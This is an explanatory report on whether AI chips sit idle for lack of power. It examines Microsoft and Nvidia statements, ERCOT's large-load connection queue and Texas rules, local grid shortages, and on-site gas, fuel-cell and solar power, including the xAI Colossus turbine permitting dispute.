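The best-known claim about customers' stockpiles comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who appeared on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a glut of computing capacity in the next two to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Nadella's reply. He said that the biggest problem was power,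 or "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". A company that couldn't do that might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", he said, adding, "In fact, that is my problem today." He said he lacked "warm shells to plug into" rather than chips.

Satya Nadella's sentence about inventory was hypothetical, since it began with "you may actually have". TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* left those words out of the quotation in its text and reported that Microsoft has the chips. That is a reasonable guess at his meaning, because he said immediately afterwards that this was his problem, but he could also have meant the slow building work he went on to describe. He didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long.

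A warm shell is an empty building that already has electricity, water and whatever else the servers need. Microsoft could therefore have been short of finished buildings, power for them, or both. The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had trouble finding places for its chips, but weaker evidence that electricity alone was the cause.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, made a similar point on an earnings call on 29 October 2025, when an analyst asked whether the industry was in a bubble. According to Microsoft's transcript, she said the company had not really been short of GPUs and ordinary processors over the past few years, but "we were short the space or the power" to put them in. She described this mainly in the past tense. She said Microsoft had spent a lot of time building that infrastructure and was now shifting its spending towards the chips themselves.

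But capacity was still short. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood said, attributing this to rising demand across many products. One quarter earlier, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), she had expected supply constraints to ease during the financial year that began in July 2025. She now expected them to last until at least the end of that financial year.

Hood never said that Microsoft owned chips it couldn't use. A company that orders only the chips it can house can be short of space and have none idle. Her plan to buy more GPUs suggests she expected to have somewhere to put them, although a company worried about future supply might buy them anyway. Both executives were also answering questions about whether the industry was building too much, and a shortage of places to put chips is a reassuring answer.

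Microsoft would have had some uninstalled chips even with enough power. Nadella planned to increase the company's AI capacity by 80% in that financial year. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate and each chip took three months to install, about 14% of them would be waiting at any time. His remark would be evidence of a serious power problem if the share waiting was well above that, but he gave no figure.

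### What the companies said a year later

Executives still described a shortage of capacity in 2026, and they blamed other constraints as well as power. The investor Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who listed "power, land, supply chain constraints" in February.

In October, Microsoft reported quarterly capital expenditures of $45.2 billion, although it had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood told analysts that the figure reflected delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She also said that demand still exceeded supply. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, nevertheless had revenue of $33.17 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*), more than the $32.32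 billion analysts had forecast.

It is hard to tell whether these delays left any sold chips waiting. Some cloud providers own the chips they rent to Microsoft. If such a provider's site was late, its chips may already have been bought and stored. In other cases Microsoft may lease only the building and fill it with its own servers, which it could order for a later date. Slow construction or missing equipment can also delay capacity, as can a lack of power.

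Microsoft's capital expenditures include certain leases, and Hood had warned in 2025 that the timing of their delivery could move the quarterly figure up or down. When capacity arrived late in 2026, the company recorded less spending in that quarter. This would be expected if at least some purchases and leases wait until there is a place for the hardware. A shortage of sites can therefore reduce spending quickly without leaving many chips idle.

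### Do continuing orders rule out a large stockpile?

Epoch AI uses similar reasoning for the whole industry. If buyers kept facing long delays, they would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install, and vendors' sales would suffer. Healthy sales growth is therefore a sign that there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. But Epoch AI notes that customers might buy chips early to secure their supply, until this becomes irrational or they can no longer afford it.

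Nvidia's sales have kept growing since Nadella's remark. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 20% more than in the previous quarter and 103% more than a year earlier. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up from about $51 billion a year earlier. If most buyers had been unable to use their chips in late 2025 and throughout the following year, they would have been doubling their purchases of equipment they couldn't use. One or two companies might do that, but it is difficult to believe that the whole market would.

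Nvidia also expects its customers to keep buying. Kerravala reports that on the November call it raised its growth forecast for the financial year 2028 from about 70% to about 75%. According to Shilov, its commitments to suppliers and customers had risen to $540 billion. These figures are good evidence of demand for chips, but Nvidia's revenue doesn't depend on how soon a customer switches a chip on.

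The test would also miss a substantial increase in the lag. Suppose chip sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year while the typical wait rose over twelve months from three months to six. The running share would fall from 80% to 63%, but running capacity would still double because the stock of sold chips would have grown 2.5-fold. Cloud companies would report strong growth and unmet demand, as Microsoft did, and would have good reason to order more. Continuing orders are therefore much stronger evidence against a severe and lasting failure to install chips than against an increase of a few months in the wait.

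Orders also respond slowly because buyers commit in advance. Meta, for instance, ended 2025 with about $30 billion of payments due in 2026 under contracts it couldn't cancel, though these covered cloud computing and other expenses as well as hardware. When chips are scarce, a buyer that declines a delivery may have to wait a long time for the next one, so it could make sense to take the chips and store them for a quarter.

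Storing chips for long rarely makes sense, and a shortage of power makes it less attractive because a company with limited electricity wants as much computing as possible from each megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, one megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100-equivalents using Hopper chips, or about 1,210 using Blackwell GB200s, 76% more. A buyer who had stored Hoppers for a year while a site waited for power would do better to fill the site with Blackwells once it opened. Older chips also lose rental value. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from around $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024.

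Nadella said on the October 2025 call that Microsoft buys new hardware every year. He said it doesn't choose one version of Nvidia's chips and "load up for all the gigawatts we have". A company that buys this way has little reason to keep a large reserve of chips for sites that may open years later.

Buyers' cash also limits how long chips can sit unused. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly for data centres, according to Herrera. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after its expenses, had turned negative by October, while Hood expected Microsoft's to stay positive through its 2027 financial year. Microsoft can therefore hold unused chips for longer than Meta, so a stockpile could persist at the richest buyers after others had cut their orders.

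## Why can a data centre wait years for a grid connection?

A data centre can wait years for power because the lines and substations near it are often full, and new ones can take longer to build than the data centre itself. Before construction starts, engineers also have to study how the new demand would affect the rest of the grid. In Texas, they have received far more requests than they can study one by one.

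The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity, publishes unusually detailed figures on requests to connect to the grid. It reports every month on large loads, which its rules define as sites of 75 megawatts or more.

### From application to energisation

The developer applies to the local utility, stating how much power the site will need and when. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator then simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to continue. Next, the engineers design the physical connection and give the developer a second estimate. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts work. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data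 centers can't plug in* (2026), every major American grid uses roughly this process for both power stations and large consumers.

One developer's withdrawal can delay others. Suppose the study for one site shows that the area needs a new line. Engineers add the line to the model they use for the next site. If the first developer then pulls out, the utility may never build the line, and the engineers may have to redo the second study.

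Studying many projects together avoids some of this repetition. ERCOT used to study each large load separately, under rules written for 40 to 50 of them at a time. It then received 225 requests in one year, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a one-time joint study called Batch Zero on 18 June 2026, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

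In its planning rules, ERCOT (2026) calls the most advanced projects "base load" and exempts them from further study in Batch Zero. It studies the other eligible projects together and divides the available grid capacity among them. Projects that don't qualify must wait for a later batch. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT plans to start the next batch around June 2027.

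The table gives the main dates and waits for a project in the joint study.

| Step | Date or duration |
|---|---|
| Developer submits its request and evidence | By 24 July 2026 |
| Developer corrects faulty technical data | 24 days after notice |
| ERCOT delivers the study results | Due 9 April 2027 |
| ERCOT completes the transmission plan | Autumn 2027 |
| Manufacturers deliver long-lead equipment | At least 18 months after the order |
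| ERCOT checks the stability of the grid | Entry deadline 5 to 8 months before energisation |

The 18 months comes from the eligibility rules that ERCOT summarised for the commission in August. Some developers can qualify as base load partly by attesting to their arrangements for long-lead equipment, which they can support with purchase orders and delivery schedules. Transformers often count as long-lead equipment. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off a faulty line, can also take years to arrive.

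These waits add up if each step has to follow the last. A developer that ordered a transformer on the day of the study results would receive it in October 2028 if delivery took 18 months, or in September 2029 if it took 128 weeks. That is two to just over three years after the application deadline, and the transformer would still need to be installed and tested. Ordering earlier saves time, but the developer risks buying a transformer for a site that never gets its connection.

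New transmission lines can take even longer. In July 2026, ERCOT listed $55.5 billion of transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction. Utilities had put about $0.6 billion of projects into service that year and planned another $6.5 billion by the end of December. At that pace, they would need nearly eight years to finish the listed projects. The pace will probably rise, because the list has grown quickly, from $32.6 billion in February, and the newest projects are still at an early stage.

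Grid operators also have to check that there will be enough generation at the peak hour. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand. A general shortage can raise prices for everyone without delaying any one site. The cost of securing capacity in PJM rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year.

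In Texas, a new site must also go through a stability assessment, which ERCOT carries out every quarter. The deadlines for entry are the first day of February, May, August and November, and a developer that misses one by a day has to wait three months for the next. Sites that met the August 2026 deadline could expect to draw power in the first quarter of 2027. After the assessment, a site still needs ERCOT's approval to energise.

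### Why AI sites need more study

AI sites are harder to model than ordinary customers, which a study of peak demand can treat as steady draws. Thousands of chips may start and stop computing together, so a site's power use can swing sharply within a second, faster than large power stations can change their output. Engineers therefore have to check whether the swings would disturb the voltage or set off oscillations elsewhere on the grid.

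Large data centres can also disrupt the grid when a fault occurs. When lightning strikes a line, the voltage nearby can dip for a fraction of a second. Engineers have traditionally designed data-centre equipment to protect the servers, so the equipment may disconnect from the grid and switch to batteries. If several large sites do this together, power stations are suddenly producing more than customers are using, and the grid's frequency rises. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through such a dip "ride-through".

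In June 2026, according to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT identified four groups of large loads with poor ride-through that could together disconnect more than 3.2 GW during a disturbance. That is 3.5% of the record peak demand ERCOT measured in July and over 6% of that month's lowest demand. In the first seven months of the year, ERCOT counted eight ride-through events at large loads but no oscillations caused by those loads. Sudden disconnection was therefore the more common problem in Texas, at least with the sites then running.

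To study either problem, engineers need a dynamic model, a simulation of how the site's equipment reacts from moment to moment. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models from developers. Only about 18% were acceptable at first review, and the others needed correction. ERCOT also missed its deadline for the models it had not yet reviewed, which it attributed to its processing limits and to wide variation in how developers submitted their data.

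The commission approved a ride-through standard in July. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a commission staff member who wrote that the reliability concerns "increase with the interconnection of each new large computational load". At the end of August, ERCOT was also considering a rule that would make developers check their models against tests of real hardware. Changes to a site that affected its ride-through would need another review. A developer that switched to a new generation of servers late in construction could therefore face more study if the new power equipment behaved differently.

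### Power stations wait in a different queue

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs quoted a queue of about 2,600 GW of power stations and storage waiting to connect to the American grid, with a median wait of five years. Neither figure covers data centres. Works in Progress reports a similar median wait for power stations of 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. The median time from request to signed agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023.

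The two queues are especially easy to confuse in Texas because they are almost the same size. At the end of June 2026, ERCOT had 1,949 requests from generation and storage projects, totalling 463 GW. In the same month it was tracking more than 438 GW of large loads. The totals don't cancel out, partly because solar farms and batteries made up 72% of the generation queue. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and batteries can only return electricity that something else has generated. Developers will also abandon many projects in both queues.

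The generation queue still affects data centres, because delays in connecting power stations make shortages at peak demand more likely. But a data centre can connect without waiting for a particular power station if the grid has spare capacity and the local lines can carry the extra load. The five-year median for power stations is therefore a poor guide to how long a data centre will wait.

### What the Texas figures measure

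The most quoted figure for Texas, given by Governor Greg Abbott on 3 August 2026, is 474 GW of connection requests, over five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of those gigawatts. The total had been 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

In its report for April 2026, ERCOT broke down a slightly smaller total, 445.8 GW of applications through 2033, by project stage.

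| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Nearly three-quarters of the total was listed as "no studies submitted", a stage where ERCOT doesn't have enough information to begin a review. That category also includes capacity that ERCOT has reviewed but not approved. If a developer asks for 1,000 megawatts and ERCOT approves 600, the other 400 go back to "no studies submitted" until someone finds a way to connect them or the developer cancels.

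Some requests for a grid connection are speculative, from developers who have land and a plan but no customer. Others are duplicates, because a developer can request power for the same project in several places to find the quickest connection. Long queues make both kinds of request more attractive. Developers also have more reason to try several sites when the cost and wait at any one of them are hard to predict.

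The size of the requests also suggests that most won't lead to data centres soon. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when the queue was a little over 200 GW, 80 of the projects in it each expected to need more than 1 GW. The 474 GW total includes about 427 GW for data centres, which is 14 times the roughly 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

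A data centre that has signed a contract with a utility may still have to wait for a connection. American Electric Power said in its results for the first quarter of 2026 that its Texas subsidiary had contracts for 41 GW of new demand through 2030, mostly from data centres. In April, the projects across all of ERCOT that had met the planning requirements or gone further totalled only 31 GW, so at least 10 GW of the contracted demand had apparently not reached that point. American Electric Power notes that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

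Large loads also use much less power than ERCOT has approved.

| 2026 | Approved to energise | Observed peak in the month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 8,926 MW | 3,966 MW | 44% |
| July | 9,456 MW | 4,370 MW | 46% |

The observed figure adds up each site's highest draw during the month, even if the sites peaked on different days, so their combined draw at any one moment was lower. For example, two sites that peaked at 100 megawatts each, a week apart, count as 200 megawatts. The April report's figure of 5.9 GW is higher because it uses each site's highest draw ever, not its highest in that month.

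Several things could explain why the sites used less than half of the power they were allowed. A large campus takes years to fill, and its operator keeps some capacity in reserve. Cryptocurrency mines, which ERCOT also counts as large loads, can shut down when electricity is expensive. Some approved sites may also be waiting for buildings, equipment or customers. Because these sites already have permission to draw more power, the 5 GW difference in June doesn't measure demand that the grid operator has refused.

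Most of the difference between 474 GW and 4 GW consists of early proposals, and the projects that do go ahead will add their load over many years, so the difference doesn't measure unmet demand either. In August 2026, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency sites had completed every ERCOT step except approval to energise. Their planned combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years is a closer measure of how much the process itself is holding up.

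At about 2.7 kilowatts of facility power per GB200 chip, 6.6 GW could eventually supply around 2.5 million chips. The number of chips waiting at these sites is at most that, and probably far lower, because some of the sites are for cryptocurrency and a developer has little reason to buy chips in 2026 for power it expects to use in 2030.

### What Texas decided in 2026

The 17 sites were waiting because of a state decision. On 3 August, Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit all data centres seeking connections before letting them proceed. He wanted details of their ownership, public incentives, power and water needs, cooling, on-site generation and effects on nearby communities. ERCOT stopped approving the energisation of data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 megawatts or more until it had checked which projects qualified for Batch Zero.

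The pause can delay a site that already has its lines and transformers. It doesn't apply to factories and other large loads, or to sites below 75 megawatts. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data-centre and cryptocurrency projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, with a combined demand of about 8.8 gigawatts. Those projects could keep connecting through their local utilities, although ERCOT planned to ask them for information too.

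On 20 August, the commission let ERCOT postpone its classification of projects (ERCOT, *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process*, 2026). In the meantime, ERCOT could include projects it had provisionally classified as base load in its quarterly stability assessments. Without that exception, the audit would have delayed these projects' energisation dates even if they later passed the audit.

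ERCOT sent utilities its provisional classifications at the start of September. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warns that a project can still lose its place if it fails verification or doesn't correct its technical data. ERCOT was also inspecting some of the sites that wanted power before April 2027. In July, it had received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry conditions, 21 of them from projects without the required connection study. ERCOT didn't plan to take those 21 any further.

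The commission eased other conditions on 18 September. It dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to meet their energisation dates, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) reports that the fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt campus, and that developers will instead pay a flat $100,000 to start a study.

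A project can now fall up to 24 months behind its energisation schedule before the utility has to report its unused capacity to ERCOT. Developers must still put up financial security, but the utility returns whatever remains after settling any outstanding bills. This makes it cheaper to hold a place on the grid for a project that may never open. The Batch Zero rules make it harder, because they require evidence such as control of the land, a customer and binding construction contracts, depending on how the project qualifies.

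At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step projects had to complete before final classification. ERCOT planned to file its report on 10 December, for a commission meeting on 17 December. ERCOT had not asked to move the April 2027 deadline for the study results, but in August it said it didn't yet know how the delay would affect the study.

### Where local grids ran out of room

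Two data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty in November 2025 because the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, couldn't supply them with electricity. Bloomberg reported that the buildings, which belonged to Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure, were designed for about 48 megawatts each and might stay empty for years. Digital Realty had applied in 2019 to build its site. The utility was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish by 2028.

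Together, the two buildings could have housed about 36,000 GB200 chips. But companies like Digital Realty lease out space, and the tenants usually bring their own servers, so the empty buildings aren't evidence that any chips were in storage.

Memphis had a similar shortage of grid power in 2024. According to Works in Progress, xAI's data centre there could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened, so the company installed gas turbines while it waited for an upgrade. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1.2 GW at its peak, 150 times the capacity of xAI's initial connection.

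In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in March 2023 because its transmission lines couldn't carry the extra demand. Requests eventually exceeded 30 GW. In July 2025, state regulators approved new terms that allowed the utility to end the pause. The terms require new data centres above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

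Requests then fell to about 13 GW. More than half of the apparent demand disappeared once developers had to make a long financial commitment, although some developers may have taken real projects to other states. Ohio's experience suggests that Texas could shorten its queue considerably by charging more for a place in it, but Texas's September decision moved in the opposite direction.

### Rules outside Texas

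American states have traditionally regulated how customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. ERCOT's grid is largely outside FERC's authority because it lies within Texas. In October 2025, the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider regulating how loads above 20 megawatts connect to the interstate transmission system. Under that proposal, large data centres in different states would follow common federal rules.

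In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for large loads that share a site with a power station, including options for customers willing to accept supply that isn't guaranteed. Under a broader plan that PJM's board announced in January 2026, large loads that brought their own new generation would get a faster route to connection, while those that didn't might have to cut their consumption before other customers when power was short. PJM could then connect a site before there was enough generation to serve it in every hour of the year.

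Ireland has gone further in making data centres responsible for their own supply. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had already in effect stopped offering them new connections around Dublin. In December 2025, the regulator decided that a new data centre seeking a connection must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the power it requests from the grid.

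China's government has more control over where data centres are built. A national programme that began in 2022 steers them towards eight computing hubs, including several in western regions with plentiful electricity, and state-owned companies run most of the grid. China also added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mainly solar and wind, which is more than four times ERCOT's record peak demand. A general shortage of generation is therefore less likely to delay a Chinese data centre, though a lack of local power lines still could.

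## Can developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers can get power without waiting for the grid, usually by burning natural gas at the data centre. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expected such plants to power about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of 2026, or 4.2 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4.

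Analysts at SemiAnalysis also counted firm orders for 75 GW of on-site equipment for AI, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. The firm sells forecasts of this market and is optimistic about it, so the small amount they expected to be running is better evidence than the orders.

### Why developers will pay more for faster power

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because AI developers can afford to pay far more for it. Ostrovsky restated the reasoning in July 2026, saying that electricity costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for the power to run them.

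Paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a faster source of electricity would be a small expense compared with the value that an idle site loses. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, a 1.1 GW site that Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity cost, 1 GW running constantly | 8.76 billion kWh × $0.05 | $0.44 billion |
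| Extra electricity cost, 1.1 GW running constantly | 9.64 billion kWh × $0.05 | $0.48 billion |
| Loss of value, site written off over five years | $35 billion ÷ 5 | $7 billion |

Paying the extra 5 cents for all five years would cost $2.4 billion, about as much as the site loses in four months without power. A developer whose hardware is already in place therefore gains by paying it if power arrives more than about four months sooner.

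A developer that hasn't bought its chips yet avoids much of the $7 billion loss but still gives up revenue. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts an AI cloud company's revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues say a company selling access to its own models can take in $100 billion. Even the lower estimate is more than 20 times the extra cost of electricity.

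The example's five cents per kilowatt-hour may be too low for a site with no grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $5 billion. Spread over 15 years, that is about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel and interest; over five years, it is 11 cents, or $1 billion a year. Even $1 billion is only about a seventh of the annual loss on an idle site, so the argument holds for a single developer even if on-site power costs much more than the example assumes.

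### Gas turbines and engines

Many developers use gas generators as "bridge power", running the site on them until the grid connection arrives and then keeping them as backup. The generators are driven by gas turbines or reciprocating engines. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for ground use. Reciprocating engines work like car engines, but a large one can be 14 metres long.

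Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and waits at the end of 2025.

| Equipment | Capital cost per kW | Time to power |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months for delivery, then 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months for delivery, then weeks for small units |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months for delivery, then weeks for small units or up to 10 months for large ones |
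| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install after delivery |

New turbines have become harder to get since then. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026, the first open delivery slots were after 2030. Developers can start sooner by renting turbines, buying used ones or switching to engines, which utilities want less.

An isolated site needs spare generators to be reliable, which adds to its cost. The American grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a site needing 200 megawatts could approach that reliability with 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Twenty-three would run at about 80% of capacity, and three would be spare or under maintenance. The engines would total 286 megawatts, 43% more than the site uses, which raises the cost from the table's $1,700–2,000 to about $2,400–2,900 per kilowatt of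 demand.

Some AI companies now accept more interruptions. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the AI data centres Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for only 99% availability, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. A developer with that target can buy fewer spares.

These plants vary widely in size and equipment. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed ten turbines with a combined rating of 360 megawatts for OpenAI's Stargate site. In Ohio, the energy company Williams was building two 200-megawatt plants for Meta. One combines 30 turbines and engines of different models, which suggests that Williams took whatever it could get quickly. The largest project near completion in September 2026 was OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where more than 500 engines were about to start powering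 up to 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity.

### Colossus and its turbines

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis far faster than a utility could have connected it. Ostrovsky reports that it brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days. The company avoided the wait for new equipment by renting 16-megawatt turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, and it added 34 truck-mounted engine systems from another supplier. By December 2025 it had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its Memphis data centres.

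Running chips on a small private power system proved harder than xAI expected. The site's demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out the shaft that connects a turbine to its generator. A large grid has hundreds of heavy spinning machines whose momentum absorbs such changes. xAI had to add 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth out the jumps.

The company repeated the approach at Colossus 2, where work began in March 2025. By late August, SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment on site for about 200 megawatts. It estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get that far at their own site. The data centre is in Memphis, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is across the border in Southaven. Mississippi treated turbines there as temporary equipment, which let the company run them for up to 12 months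 without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's Permit Board approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the temporary turbines under the Clean Air Act. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year, but Holbrook and colleagues report that the exemption doesn't cover turbines above a small size, which the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026. Mississippi relied on a state rule, so the dispute is partly about whether a state can treat trailer-mounted turbines as temporary.

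Regulators' emails reported in July 2026 showed that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines without permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Later that month, the company said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

The Justice Department then intervened on the company's side. In October it asked the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). But *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 November that the judge had refused to dismiss the case. That decision lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether the company broke the law.

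A power plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year normally needs a full federal review before construction. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 20 times that threshold. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighbourhoods near the first Colossus site after the turbines arrived. Residents near the Southaven plant have also sued over its noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

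Despite this, the company was still using dozens of temporary turbines to power its expansion in September 2026, Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Colossus therefore shows how quickly a developer can get power if it starts before the permit questions are settled, but it is a poor guide to how long a developer needs if it has to get a full air permit first.

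### Fuel cells, and solar power with batteries

A fuel cell produces electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It still emits carbon dioxide but far less nitrogen oxide than a turbine, so it can often avoid the strictest air permits. Bloom Energy has almost all the fuel cell orders for data centres, about 3.8 GW. Its fuel cells cost roughly twice as much per kilowatt as gas turbines, and the stacks that produce the electricity last only five or six years.

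Few large fuel-cell plants existed at the end of 2025, and the biggest produced tens of megawatts. Google plans 900 megawatts in Wyoming, and the cloud company Nebius has replaced a planned gas-burning plant with 328 megawatts of fuel cells. Fuel cells adjust slowly when demand changes, so they need supercapacitors, which store small amounts of electricity and release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a planned 2,450-megawatt plant in New Mexico could need about 1,600 megawatts of supercapacitors, while the largest existing supercapacitor installation they cite has 58 megawatts.

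Solar panels with batteries burn no fuel, so they don't need an air permit. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have powered a small data centre this way since June 2025, with 12 megawatts of panels, 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries and a grid connection as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of interruptions. In March 2026, the companies announced an expansion to 20 megawatts.

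A gigawatt site would be much harder to supply. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a constant load of 1 GW needs 4 GW of panels. Running the site through 14 hours of darkness takes 14 GWh of storage, over 220 times as much as at Sparks, and a run of cloudy days would require more. The cost per kilowatt therefore depends heavily on the weather, the reliability the owner wants and whether the grid is available as backup.

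An isolated solar site also needs equipment to handle electrical faults. During a short circuit, a spinning generator produces a surge of current that trips the circuit breakers. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that limit this surge, so the breakers may not trip. The owner can solve this by adding large spinning machines called synchronous condensers, which burn no fuel but add to the cost.

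### Using less power at peak hours

Developers can also offer to cut their demand when the grid is under strain, in return for an earlier connection. A data centre could switch to its own generators, move work to another site or run fewer jobs. The American Public Power Association lists all three as forms of load flexibility.

The best-known estimate of how much this could help comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues. They examined 22 balancing authorities, which match electricity supply and demand in their regions and together serve 95% of America's peak demand. For each, they calculated how much new load the grid could take before total demand exceeded what planners are prepared to serve, provided the new customers cut their use when necessary.

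A simplified example shows why small cuts make so much room. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW, and a new data centre would draw a constant 10 GW. Existing demand exceeds 90 GW for only 40 hours a year, by an average of 5 GW. The data centre would have to cut its use by an average of 5 GW during those hours, or 200 GWh in total. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 GWh it would use in a year at full power.

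The study's main result is the 76 GW that Ostrovsky cites, which assumes an average cut of 0.25%. Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* reports that this is about 10% of US peak demand. With a 1% cut, the figure rises to 126 GW, according to Utility Dive.

The benefit falls as more customers use the same spare capacity. If 76 GW of new load cut its annual electricity use by 0.25%, the total cut would be 1.7 TWh a year. At 126 GW and 1%, it would be 11 TWh. Adding 50 GW therefore increases the total cut more than sixfold, because the grid is under strain for many more hours.

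The Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the study, calls the result "a first-order estimate". CFR goes further, writing that roughly 100 GW could connect with no new power supply or delivery infrastructure. That is too optimistic to assume for any particular site, because the local lines and transformers may still be full.

The study found room for 10 GW in ERCOT at a 0.5% cut, according to S&P Global. That is only about 2% of the 474 GW that developers have requested there.

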